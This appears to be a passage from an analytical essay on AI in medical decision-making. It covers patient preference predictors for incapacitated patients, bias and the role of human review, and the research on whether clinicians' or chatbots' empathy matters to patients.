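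*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, December 2025) reports a test of an AI proxy for advance care planning, in which people record their wishes before they become too ill to express them. Fifteen people in Singapore told the system, ACPAgent, about their goals and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. In each of five scenarios, they decided whether they would want resuscitation, then saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons. They said they agreed with the recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%.

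But in nine of those 65 cases, the person had first chosen the opposite. The agent therefore matched people's own prior choices in only 56 cases, or 75%. Giving everyone the most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53, so the personal information added very little. In those nine cases, the agent may have helped people think, or it may have talked them out of what they wanted. A conscious person can reconsider the reasons and change back, but if the agent made the same recommendation for an unconscious patient, it would be wrong about what that patient had chosen.

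### Whether a prediction can stand in for a choice

Critics of preference predictors object that predicting what a patient would choose is not the same as letting the patient choose. The objection applies when a machine guesses Ruth's wishes instead of asking her. But Tom cannot make this decision himself, and his wife's substituted judgement is also a prediction.

Tom's wife may still have a better claim to make the decision. He might have wanted her to decide even if she sometimes guessed wrong, because he trusted her or because she would have to live with the result. Or he might have wanted to spare her. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested letting people state in an advance directive whether they would prefer a surrogate or a predictor. Tom could then have chosen who or what would decide about the ventilator, though he would not have made that decision himself.

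*Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary program called CareDecider that patients legally appoint as their proxy. In the example, a woman falls into a coma after a car crash, with almost no chance of cognitive recovery. She had told the program she was strongly religious, and 97% of its other strongly religious users wanted life-sustaining treatment in all circumstances. The program estimates with 94% confidence that she would want it too. She chose her proxy, but its decision is based largely on the wishes of other people who share her religion. She might belong to the other 3%, or have reasons of her own that the program's questions never covered.

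The personalised predictor is meant to solve this by using the patient's own words. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if Tom's emails reveal what he would want, the predictor is unnecessary because his family should read the emails instead. If they don't, she argues, the model will fill the gap with patterns from its general training, and the result will sound like Tom without reflecting his views. She proposes software that finds relevant passages and shows them word for word, with the date and context, so that the family can tell a joke from a considered wish.

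Marchegiani's proposal is safer, because relatives can check a quotation more easily than a prediction. But she overlooks that many messages can together be strong evidence, even if each one is weak. For example, Tom may have written hundreds of messages about how much he hated depending on people without ever mentioning ventilators. A good model might weigh such messages better than an exhausted family could, though nobody has yet shown that one does.

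People also disagree about what to predict. A patient might refuse an injection only because they fear needles. Earp and colleagues say that a predictor should then follow the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen otherwise. This is sensible, but it means that testing how well a machine predicts choices doesn't quite measure how well it does what they want.

### Relief for families, or the loss of a role

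Many relatives find these decisions agonising, and a prediction could relieve them of some of the guilt. One participant in Singapore said his mother had wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her final hours he told the doctor the opposite. Another said she would trust the agent over relatives who "want you to live no matter what". Six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

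A prediction could also make the decision harder for the family. If it gives a 70% chance that Tom would refuse treatment, his wife may feel she has to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors, and that they could decline to see the prediction. Declining works less well if Tom's brother wants to see it and his wife doesn't.

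Relatives who have made decisions for patients seem willing to use a tool that predicts a patient's preferences, but not to let it decide for them. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea. They generally thought that surrogates should determine how decisions are made, and some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. The other five would not use a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that predictions could improve best-interest decisions too.

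### Learning to undervalue disabled lives

A predictor that learns from the public will also learn the public's fears of disability. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most seriously ill patients rated incontinence, relying on a feeding or breathing tube, or needing care from others as no better than death. Yet people often adapt. In Harvard Gazette's *It’s inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?*, the bioethicist Rebecca Brendel points out that some people report a better quality of life a year after devastating injuries, even quadriplegia, than they had before.

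Defenders can answer that substituted judgement should follow Tom's values, including his dread of dependence, and that his relatives may have the same prejudices. This is a good answer if Tom thought about dependence and said he dreaded it, but a much weaker one if the machine infers his dread from what healthy people his age tend to say, because it may then attribute to him a prejudice he never had. Surveying people who already live with severe disabilities would help, although those too badly injured to communicate could not take part.

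Similar problems arise with race. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients, and notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. A predictor trained mostly on white patients might therefore wrongly predict that a Black patient would refuse treatment. If it used race to correct for this, it would be predicting a person's wishes from their ethnic group.

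### The Italian committee's rejection

In 2024, Brender and colleagues proposed using AI for patients with no advance directive and nobody who could reliably report their wishes. The AI would search recorded conversations with doctors for the patient's preferences, or build a "social portrait" from purchases and social media. In its position paper, *Artificial intelligence in end-of-life decision-making processes* (Furlan, Zamperetti and colleagues, 2026), the ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society for anaesthesia and intensive care, concludes that this proposal "should be rejected in its current form".

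The committee is concerned that patients may speak less openly when they know a machine is recording, and that a transcript loses tone and facial expression. A model might also give too little weight to the one conversation in which a patient said clearly what they wanted, because it differed from all the others. The committee's other main worry is that doctors, who already have little time or training for these conversations, would leave them to software. It remains open to future tools, but wants clear accountability, audits and oversight even for systems that only advise.

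These are good reasons to talk to patients earlier, but they help less when a patient is already unconscious and has no family. The alternative to an imperfect portrait of that patient's wishes may then be a guess by a doctor who has never met them.

### Who should have the final word

The case for consulting an AI is stronger because Tom cannot speak. If he could, a prediction of his wishes would add almost nothing to his own answer. His wife and brother are guessing what he would want, and they disagree. An AI's prediction may be at least as accurate as either guess.

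But his silence weakens the case for letting the machine decide, because he can no longer correct it. At 70.6% accuracy, it would also make many errors that others could catch. By the earlier formula for a doctor's review, a human reviewer would improve the results if they were more than 2.4 times as likely to correct a wrong prediction as to overturn a right one. Tom's wife would probably miss that threshold if she always substituted her own guess, but she might well meet it if she overrode the prediction only when she remembered something he had said. There is usually time to ask her, because a decision to withdraw life support, unlike a defibrillator's shock, can wait for a conversation.

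Even an accurate probability does not settle what to do. Let *p* be the chance that Tom would want life support, and suppose that wrongly ending his life is *k* times as bad as wrongly prolonging it. Continuing is then the better choice whenever

*p* > 1/(1 + *k*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the doctors should stop when *p* is 30%. If wrongly ending his life is nine times as bad, they should continue unless *p* is below 10%. Somebody has to choose *k*, and a machine that acted on its prediction alone would have that choice built in, as Watson's ranking had a goal built in. Ideally *k* would reflect Tom's own values, since some people fear a prolonged death more than an early one.

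The case for letting a machine make the final decision is therefore strongest when the patient asked for this in advance, knew how often the machine is wrong, and said which kind of mistake they feared more. A patient with no relatives and no directive has a strong claim to a prediction of what they would want, because doctors tend to guess this less accurately than families do. But that patient never agreed to let a machine decide, and a doctor or ethics committee can use the prediction without being bound by it. Earp and colleagues, who have done most to promote the personalised predictor, also want it to begin only as an aid, with relatives and clinicians responsible for the decision.

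## The argument that medical decisions require human empathy

Tom's wife may guess his wishes less accurately than a machine would, but she cares what happens to him. Many people want anyone who makes a medical decision to care about the patient, which is why opponents of delegating to AI argue that such decisions require human empathy.

Empathy includes cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person thinks and feels, and affective empathy, which is being moved by those feelings or sharing them. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* adds concern for the other person's welfare and a readiness to help, often called compassion. The paper predicts that AI will become very good at recognising emotions, but argues that current AI neither shares them nor feels concern.

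The claim that medical decisions require empathy can mean three things. Doctors may need empathy to reach the right decision. They may need it because patients who feel understood tell them more and follow their treatment. Or they may owe it to patients even if it doesn't improve the results. If a machine decided well without empathy, the first claim would be false, but the other two could still be true. No trial could settle the third, because it is a moral claim.

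### Judging what is at stake for a patient

The medical profession long treated doctors' feelings as an obstacle to good judgement. *Empathy Is a Protective Factor of Burnout in Physicians* traces the ideal of "detached concern" to the physician William Osler, who argued in 1906 that doctors must neutralise their emotions to understand their patients.

*The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning*, a philosophy paper on medical AI, argues that doctors and machines without empathy will misjudge which diagnoses to pursue. It starts from Immanuel Kant's view that a sense of duty alone does not show us who needs help or what their trouble is like. He therefore advised people to visit sickrooms and debtors' prisons instead of avoiding them. A doctor can learn what matters to a patient by imagining the situation from that patient's point of view.

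The paper applies this idea to two stages of diagnosis. A doctor first decides which conditions could explain the symptoms, and then which of them to investigate or treat first. Doctors can't answer either question from probability alone, because they often test early for an unlikely condition that would be terrible to miss. Philosophers call the danger of acting on a false conclusion "inductive risk".

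In an invented example, a patient has a 2% chance of a serious disease, and only an invasive test can detect it. Let *p* be the probability of the disease, *L* the harm of missing it and *C* the harm of the test. The test is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*

If a patient has a 2% chance of having the disease, the test is worth having only if missing the disease would be more than 50 times as bad as having the test. For most patients it might be 80 times as bad, so they should have the test. But if the test sometimes leaves a hand slightly numb, a professional violinist might judge missing the disease to be only 30 times as bad, in which case she should not have the test.

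A machine might estimate *p* better than any doctor, but the paper argues that it would still misjudge *L* and *C* because it has never been afraid, confused or hopeful. Telling it about the violinist's career would not be enough, since it might not ask about such things when they matter, or might misinterpret the answer. The paper therefore recommends limiting AI to narrow diagnostic tasks under close supervision by physicians, and argues that better technology is unlikely to remove these limits unless machines acquire empathy.

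The paper's main evidence is an algorithm that Meier and colleagues built in 2022 to advise doctors on ethical decisions. It described each case with 20 parameters, such as whether the patient wanted to make the choice. Barwise and Pickering concluded that there was no evidence that it would work outside the setting it was trained in. This is weak evidence about today's language models, which are trained on a vast amount of human writing, including accounts of illness. The paper also concedes that it has not proved that empathy is the only way to understand a patient's interests.

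In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, o1-preview listed "cannot-miss" diagnoses about as well as doctors did. It should have done especially badly at this if machines could not judge what was at stake. ChatGPT Health's bad advice on worsening asthma fits the paper's prediction better, but one case can't show that a lack of empathy caused the error.

Human empathy is not a very accurate way of learning what patients want. Stefanello (2021), in *Your pain is not mine*, cites nine experiments in which people predicted a partner's preferences and opinions. Instructing them to take the partner's perspective did not make their predictions more accurate, and may have made them less so. A doctor who wants to know how much a violinist values her hand should ask her, and an AI can ask her too. Researchers can test whether it asks when it should.

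### What patients tell a doctor who seems to care

The bioethicist Jodi Halpern offers an alternative to detached concern. She argues that a doctor who feels a little of a patient's anxiety can use that feeling to imagine what the illness is like for that patient, rather than how the doctor would feel in the same position. *Empathy in patient care* adopts her term for this attitude, "engaged curiosity", meaning a real and emotionally involved interest in how things look to the patient.

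With two philosophers, Halpern also explains how empathy improves care. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, describe three benefits:

- Patients reveal more. A patient may mention anxiously that a headache kept coming back, and explain further only if the doctor seems to grasp why it matters. The details can change the diagnosis, for example if they show whether exhaustion came before a depression or after it.
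- Patients are more likely to follow their treatment. They ignore or alter about half of all medical recommendations. Trust in the doctor is the best predictor of whether they comply, and trust depends heavily on whether the doctor seems worried when the patient describes something worrying.
- Patients cope better with bad news. Cancer patients who sensed empathy when they discussed their diagnosis sought treatment and support more actively than those who did not.

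Much of this evidence links how patients see their doctor to what they do next. Some of the link may have another cause, such as hopefulness, which could make patients more likely both to find their doctor kind and to take their pills. But even a modest effect on behaviour could matter more than a difference in accuracy, for example if patients are more likely to take a drug they need when someone they trust explains it.

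| Who chooses and explains the drug | Patients prescribed the right drug | Share who take it | Patients who take the right drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor does both | 800 | 70% | 560 |
| A machine does both, and patients feel ignored | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| A machine chooses, and a trusted nurse explains | 900 | 70% | 630 |

The doctor does more good than the machine alone, despite making twice as many mistakes. But the best arrangement is for the machine to decide and a nurse to talk to the patient. The nurse doesn't have to authorise anything, so this benefit of empathy is a reason to keep people in contact with patients, but a much weaker reason to require a person to approve the machine's decisions.

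Disclosure is different because it comes before the decision, and the machine can't use what a patient never mentions. But patients don't always find it easier to confide in a human. In the British research by Townsend and colleagues, one participant worried about discussing past trauma, but two others thought they might speak more freely to a machine. One of them did not want to tell a human doctor certain things "for risk of being judged".

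Dividing the work between a machine and a nurse could also weaken trust. Patients usually trust a doctor because they believe she is competent and wants to help them. If the machine supplies the competence and the nurse the goodwill, her goodwill may not reassure patients about a decision that she did not make and can't explain. They might instead rely on the machine as they rely on a blood test, without thinking about anyone's motives. Such reliance may be enough for a blood-pressure pill, but perhaps not for a treatment that leaves someone weak and dependent for months.

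Many supporters of medical AI hope it will free doctors to spend more time with patients. *The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning* quotes Sparrow and Hatherley's objection that hospitals, especially for-profit ones, are likely to use the time to see more patients. Hospitals can also neglect empathy without AI. Robert Francis, who led the inquiry into failures of care at Mid Staffordshire in England, later described the "huge pressure" on hospitals there to balance their books. The benefits Halpern describes depend on patients feeling that someone cares, and they may not feel that with a hurried doctor.

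A machine might give patients empathy. AusDoc's *We've built a system where AI provides the empathy* reports that researchers rated AI's written replies as more empathic than those of health professionals in 13 of 15 studies, but this would not reassure Halpern and her co-authors.

### Whether imitation empathy wrongs the patient

Montemayor and colleagues argue that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". They accept that a machine may become very good at recognising emotions, but they think empathy requires one emotional being to respond to another and to pay attention out of a wish to help. In their view, a machine only applies general patterns to a particular patient, so any help it gives is accidental. They compare a machine that reads emotions without sharing them to a psychopath, who can understand people well and use that understanding to manipulate them.

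They call the imitation "empathy*" and think it is wrong even if it makes patients feel better. It deceives people who believe it is real, such as some patients with dementia. Even when patients know they are talking to a machine, calling it empathy could mislead the public about what they are getting. Health systems short of money could then pay for fewer hours of human care, until sick people no longer expected human empathy. The three would accept software that helps people reflect on their feelings, as long as nobody calls it empathy.

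The claim that a machine can help only by accident is hard to accept. A defibrillator doesn't want to save anyone, but its successes aren't accidents, because engineers designed and tested it to save lives. Montemayor and colleagues also say that a person can empathize without any particular conscious feelings. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious, but it does depend on engineers being unable to build anything equivalent to a motive to help. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* adds that medicine usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. AI could plausibly meet that definition without feeling anything.

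The warning about declining expectations is harder to dismiss, because it would apply even to a perfect imitation of empathy. It is a prediction about how health systems will behave, and the pressure to save money makes it believable. But it concerns replacing human care, and they exempt diagnosis and the efficient use of resources, where they think AI has "enormous potential". Their argument therefore mostly doesn't apply to a machine that reads scans or adjusts insulin, even if nobody approves its decisions.

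*The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, bases its objection on recognition, an idea from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. Two people recognise each other when each treats the other as a person whose view counts. The article argues that recognition is more fundamental than empathy because honesty and respect for autonomy depend on it. For example, a doctor who did not see a patient as a person could still give her accurate information, but would not be treating her as someone who deserved the truth.

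According to the article, patients can justifiably expect mutual recognition when they meet a clinician, and a chatbot cannot provide it. Chatbots nevertheless imitate how people express recognition, which the article calls an "alienating absurdity". Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, also counts recognition among clinicians' duties, along with compassion, communication, creating trust and respect for autonomy. She rejects replacing clinicians with AI, partly because AI has a limited capacity to fulfil these duties, but supports using it to assist clinicians.

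The need for recognition explains why a patient might object to care from an AI even if the results were good. If a chatbot told Ruth that her cancer had returned, its words could be accurate and gentle, and she could still feel that nobody had been with her when she heard the news. But this argument applies only when a patient and a clinician meet, and many medical decisions don't involve a meeting. An implanted defibrillator that restarts a man's heart while he sleeps does not wrong him by failing to recognise him. A doctor who only approves a machine's orders doesn't meet the patients either, so her approval gives them no recognition.

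People can also usually waive what others owe them. If a patient would rather talk to software, a doctor does not respect him more by insisting on a conversation. But the worry about declining expectations remains, because one patient's choice could affect the care available to others. If most patients stopped asking for a person, a clinic might stop employing one.

### The child on the waiting list

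Some critics think empathy makes decisions worse. Their best-known evidence is a waiting-list experiment that Batson and colleagues (1995) reported in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a seriously ill child waiting for help from a charity. The researchers asked some to listen objectively and others to imagine how Sheri felt. All participants could then move her into a group that would get help immediately, but children with stronger claims would have to wait longer as a result.

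About a third of the objective listeners moved Sheri up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings. In the team's other experiment, participants assigned tasks to other people, and those who felt empathy for one person tended to favour that person. The participants who showed this favouritism still agreed that it was less fair and less moral.

The participants heard from only one child, and might have chosen differently if they had met every family on the list. But a doctor asking for a bed or an early appointment often knows only her own patient and has never met the other patients.

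In *Against Empathy*, the psychologist Paul Bloom built a general case on findings like this. Persson and Savulescu (2017) quote his main charges in their reply, *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*. Bloom calls empathy a "spotlight" that makes us care about particular people in front of us and neglect those we can't see. He says it favours people who are close or similar to us, and that it is insensitive to numbers because nobody can feel the pain of more than one or two people at once. He defines empathy as feeling what you believe others feel, so his target is affective empathy. He considers cognitive empathy morally neutral, since con men and torturers have it as well as good people.

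Stefanello applies a similar criticism to medicine. She cites brain-imaging research in which Chinese and Caucasian participants responded less strongly to seeing a face painfully stimulated when the person was of another race. Doctors often differ from their patients in ethnicity, class and experience, so relying on empathy could worsen inequalities such as those in the treatment of pain. She also warns that sharing patients' distress can contribute to burnout.

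Bloom recommends compassion instead, which he describes as warmth and concern for others without sharing their suffering. But the waiting-list experiment does not support this alternative, because Batson describes the emotion he studies as "sympathy, compassion, tenderness, and the like" in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009). The 1995 paper is subtitled "When compassion and justice conflict". Persson and Savulescu point out that people feel more compassion for those they know, and more for one identifiable person than for an anonymous crowd. *The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning* adds that a compassionate person who doesn't understand someone else's perspective may misjudge what would help them.

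Persson and Savulescu would rather correct empathy than abandon it. They argue that we can choose whose feelings to imagine, and can use reason to recognise that a stranger's pain is as bad as a friend's. To care properly about a large group, we can imagine one member's suffering and remind ourselves that everyone else's is just as real. However, the participants who favoured Sheri had also imagined her feelings deliberately, because the researchers told them to. Deliberately imagining people's feelings only makes empathy fairer if we do it for everyone affected, and a busy doctor can't do that for a whole waiting list.

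Other research suggests that empathy can extend beyond people like ourselves. Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues (1997), in *Empathy and Attitudes*, found that inducing empathy for a young woman with AIDS improved attitudes towards people with AIDS in general. Empathy for a homeless man had a similar effect on attitudes towards homeless people. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, studied 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 119 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their donations, and found that empathy and reasoning both contribute to altruism towards strangers. These results count against Bloom's view that we would be better off without empathy, but they don't show that using empathy to rank patients would be fair.

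Empathy therefore seems a poor way to choose between patients who compete for an organ or a bed. It is less risky when a doctor and one patient are choosing between treatments, though even then a doctor who gives a likeable patient an extra twenty minutes may take that time from another patient. Bloom has since co-written *In praise of empathic AI*, which argues that machines can express empathy without the biases that affect people. Machines may still have their own biases, as did the models that ordered more scans for richer patients.

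### Decisions, conversations and care

Many doctors make decisions without feeling empathy for the patient at the time. A pathologist may diagnose cancer in someone she never meets. A surgeon who finds unexpected bleeding has to concentrate on the blood vessel, and a triage officer at a train crash has to leave a screaming passenger to treat a silent one who can't breathe. In *Between scientific capital and emotional capital*, a 2026 study of Swedish medical students, one student described "disconnecting empathy more or less temporarily" as a coping strategy that doctors learn. The students also thought empathy was important for diagnosis, so they may have meant that doctors need it only at some moments.

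Defenders of the requirement can reply that empathy shaped these decisions earlier, for instance when a laboratory weighed missed cancers against unnecessary surgery while writing its rule for doubtful samples. But then people need empathy when they write the rule, and neither a pathologist nor a machine needs it again to apply the rule to each sample.

The requirement for empathy applies more directly to the conversations and care around a decision. *Why care resists coding* (2026) distinguishes AI that supports a clinician, AI that shapes contact between clinician and patient, and AI that replaces some of that contact. It objects morally mainly to replacement, and accepts that AI may support clinicians in a way compatible with good care if people remain responsible. On this view, a hospital could let a machine choose a cancer drug and still have a person tell the patient, answer her questions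 and stay with her afterwards.

That division is hard to maintain when the conversation is itself the treatment. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) gives psychotherapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness as examples of care in which patients do better when they feel cared for. A therapist decides from moment to moment whether to press a question or wait, based on how the patient responds. If patients need to feel that the therapist cares, handing those decisions to a machine removes much of the human care.

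Utah's pilot programs differ in how much empathy they call for. Renewing a blood-pressure pill calls for little, provided the patient can reach a person when something is wrong. Legion Health's antidepressant renewals may be just as routine for a stable patient, but someone whose depression is returning might answer "fine" to every question on a screen and admit the truth only to a person who seemed worried about them.

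## What experiments show about empathy from machines

If patients need empathy in order to open up and follow their treatment, empathy from clinicians should make them healthier. If only humans can supply that empathy, patients should also notice that it is missing when a machine replies to them. Trials modestly support the first prediction. The evidence so far goes against the second, though most of the people who judged the machines were not patients.

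### What a clinician's empathy does for health

Patients who rate their doctors as empathetic report less pain. *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes* (Licciardone, Tran and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,470 American adults with chronic low back pain for a year. The patients first rated their doctor's empathy on the CARE measure, a ten-question scale that runs from 10 to 50. Those who gave 30 or more reported average pain of 6.3 out of 10 over the year, compared with 6.7 for the rest, after adjustment for age, other illnesses, treatment and similar factors. Empathy was more strongly linked to good outcomes than opioids or back surgery were.

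This kind of comparison doesn't establish that kindness works better than surgery. People with the worst back problems are the most likely to have surgery, which makes it look ineffective. Low mood could also lead a patient to rate both the doctor and the pain worse. The researchers adjusted for a history of depression, but that only partly corrects for this.

The same doubt applies to *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations*, which also covers face-to-face appointments with general practitioners (GPs). In those appointments, the odds of being satisfied were about 36 times as high for patients whose empathy scores for their GP were in the top third as for those whose scores were in the bottom third. A link that strong suggests that both questionnaires partly measured whether the patient liked the doctor.

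Random assignment avoids these problems. *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations* examines seven randomised trials from a review by Howick and colleagues, which compared patients whose clinicians had trained to be more empathic with patients whose clinicians had not. To combine trials that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary:

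*d* = (average of one group − average of the other)/standard deviation

The pooled benefit was 0.18, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.32. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the chance that a random patient from the better group does better than a random patient from the other is

Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For a *d* of 0.18, the chance is 55%, while no effect at all would give 50%. The benefit may also fade, since Licciardone and colleagues point out that the trials never measured outcomes beyond three weeks.

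*Clinical and cost-effectiveness of communication skills e-learning for primary care practitioners* (Bishop, Becque and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial involving 233 GPs, nurses, physiotherapists and other practitioners in England and Wales, and 1,682 of their patients. Some practices got an online course of about 80 minutes in expressing empathy and realistic optimism. Practitioners who took it felt more confident for months afterwards, but their patients had no less pain and felt no better able to cope.

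However, patients with muscle or joint pain gave the trained practitioners almost the same empathy score as the others, 39.2 compared with 39.6. Because patients noticed no extra empathy, the trial provides little evidence about how empathy affects pain. It does suggest that a short course is not enough to make busy clinicians seem more caring.

A clinician's empathy probably helps patients, but trials have established only a small, short-term effect. They don't show exactly how empathy helps. Empathic clinicians might choose better treatments, or patients might cope better because someone listened to them. The second explanation seems more likely, because the training in these trials was about communication. If so, the results support the claim that empathy changes how patients respond, but offer little support for the claim that doctors need empathy to make the right decision.

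### Machine replies in writing

This line of research began with a comparison published in 2023. Ayers and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 195 health questions that physicians had already answered for free on a Reddit forum. Clinicians who had not asked the questions themselves then read both sets of replies without knowing who had written them. They judged 45.1% of the chatbot's replies and 4.6% of the physicians' to be empathetic, according to Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*.

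In most such studies, AI was rated more empathic than clinicians, including in 13 of the 15 reviewed in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025). The review pooled the studies with usable data, all of which tested ChatGPT, and found that ChatGPT had an average advantage of 0.87 on the *d* scale. By the formula above, a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would have a 73% chance of seeming more empathic than a randomly chosen reply from a clinician. But the results varied widely between studies.

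| What the raters read | Who rated it | AI's advantage (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients' complaints | Laypeople and health professionals | 2.08 |
| Replies to Reddit questions (Ayers and colleagues) | Clinicians | 1.91 |
| Transcripts from a hospital reception desk | Laypeople and health professionals | 0.79 |
| Replies to messages from internal medicine patients | Health professionals | 0.48 |
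| Replies to emails about multiple sclerosis | People standing in for patients | 0.15 |
| Replies to messages from dermatology patients | Laypeople and health professionals | −0.99 |

AI's smaller advantages deserve more attention than its big ones. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures of empathy, often a single question. The multiple sclerosis study used the validated CARE measure, and ChatGPT led by only 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50. Clinicians replied to their own patients, with access to the records, only in the internal medicine and dermatology studies. AI did better than the clinicians in one and worse in the other. The Reddit physicians, who were writing to strangers without pay, are a much easier standard to beat.

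The chatbot also has more time than physicians do. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025), trained students coded 65 of the Reddit exchanges without knowing who had written each reply. On a scale from 1 to 3 for how rushed the replies seemed, the physicians averaged 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11. The chatbot also offered more reassurance, acknowledged feelings more often and responded more closely to what the person had written. In one study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's full answers about plastic surgery seemed more empathic than the clinicians' replies, but its brief answers had no significant advantage.

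A patient benefits from an unhurried reply whatever the reason for it, so the machine's advantage is real. But these studies compare machines, which are under no time pressure, with doctors who often have to hurry, so they don't show how a machine would compare with a doctor who had half an hour.

Richter and colleagues pooled just four studies and found an even larger advantage, with a *d* of 1.02. They found no randomised trials of how language models affect communication between doctors and patients, and no study that directly assessed long-term trust. Their search ended in March 2025, and the models in these studies are now old. Newer models may well write better replies, but we would still lack ratings from the patients themselves.

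### From text to speech

Patients usually see or hear their doctor, and a doctor can show concern by leaning forward or pausing. None of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed had raters listen to a machine.

The closest experiment was a randomised trial at an outpatient reception desk in China, the source of the transcripts in the table. Software turned patients' spoken questions into text, a version of GPT-3.5 wrote an answer, and the patients heard it read aloud. A human supervisor could block unsafe replies. The trial compared the system with reception nurses on live questions from patients, so it was more realistic than a test on Reddit posts. But the raters were observers who read transcripts, so they could not judge the machine's voice or the nurses' facial expressions. Answering questions at a reception desk also requires less empathy than talking with a patient about cancer.

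A voice alone may be able to convey empathy. In the study of GPs, patients who gave high empathy scores were much more likely to feel able to cope with their illness, and the link was about as strong by telephone as face to face. A talking machine might therefore do well on the phone, where Howcroft and colleagues would like to see trials, but it would still be at a disadvantage beside a hospital bed.

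These comparisons are evidence that a machine's words need not seem cold, but they don't show that patients would confide in the machine or take the drug it recommends. AI that sounds more empathic won't necessarily make patients healthier. The trials of empathy's effect on health involved human clinicians, and the benefit may depend on patients believing that a person is concerned about them.

### When people know who wrote the reply

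Most of the raters did not know which replies came from a machine. Patients usually should know, and knowing changes how they feel about a reply. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, reports nine studies with over 6,000 participants. People rated the same message as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written it.

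Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated an experiment in which participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. The researchers told some participants that an AI was writing the reply and others that another participant was, but AI wrote every reply. In the original study, the 725 participants rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic (*d* = 0.34). The effect persisted in Zhao's replication, which used a newer model and 272 participants (*d* = 0.47).

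The label affected some kinds of empathy more than others. In Zhao's experiment, it affected whether people felt that the writer shared their feelings and cared about them, but made no significant difference to how well they felt the writer understood them. Rubin and colleagues found the same pattern in another of their studies. People seem fairly willing to credit a machine with cognitive empathy but doubt its affective empathy and concern.

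These participants were not patients, and every reply came from AI, so the experiments don't show whether an honestly labelled machine would do worse than a real doctor. Ruben and colleagues came closer to answering that. They showed replies from the Reddit exchanges to 1,454 Americans, who imagined they had asked the question. Each participant read one reply and was told, truthfully or not, that a chatbot or a physician had written it. The average empathy ratings, out of 5, were as follows.

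| Actual writer | Participants believed a chatbot wrote it | Participants believed a physician wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Participants rated a reply about 0.3 points higher when they believed a physician had written it, and about 1 point higher when the chatbot had actually written it. When the labels were accurate, they still rated the chatbot's reply higher than the physician's (3.30 versus 2.58) and trusted it more. The analysis excluded people who could not remember which label they had seen, so the label may matter less to patients who barely notice it.

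The highest-rated replies were written by the chatbot but presented under a physician's name. Hospitals might therefore want doctors to send AI's replies as their own, but the benefit would last only as long as patients didn't find out. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that, in research by Rubin and colleagues, people felt much less positive about a human's reply if they thought AI had helped to write it. Montemayor and colleagues' complaint about deception would also apply, even though a doctor had signed the message.

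According to Nautilus, 40% of participants in a further experiment were willing to wait up to two years for a human reply, while the other 60% preferred an immediate reply from a chatbot. Two years is so long that their answers probably reflect how people feel about chatbots more than what they would do. A patient with chest pain can't wait at all, and someone worried about a mole loses more by waiting than someone who wants sympathy after an argument.

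### Whether empathy has to cost something

Perry thinks people have good reason to value the human reply more. Empathy takes effort, and people have limited time and attention, so a person who listens to you has chosen to give you some of theirs, while a machine gives up nothing. She told Nautilus that chatbots can take another person's perspective and signal a wish to help, but that one that says it feels your pain is "just faking it".

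*In praise of empathic AI*, by Michael Inzlicht, Paul Bloom and colleagues, presents the machine's lack of effort as a strength. People find empathy tiring and often avoid it, while a machine can be as patient with its thousandth user as with its first. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Desmond Ong similarly says that he can text an AI at 2 a.m. and it will stay with him for as long as he needs. A patient lying awake before an operation may otherwise have no one to talk to at that hour.

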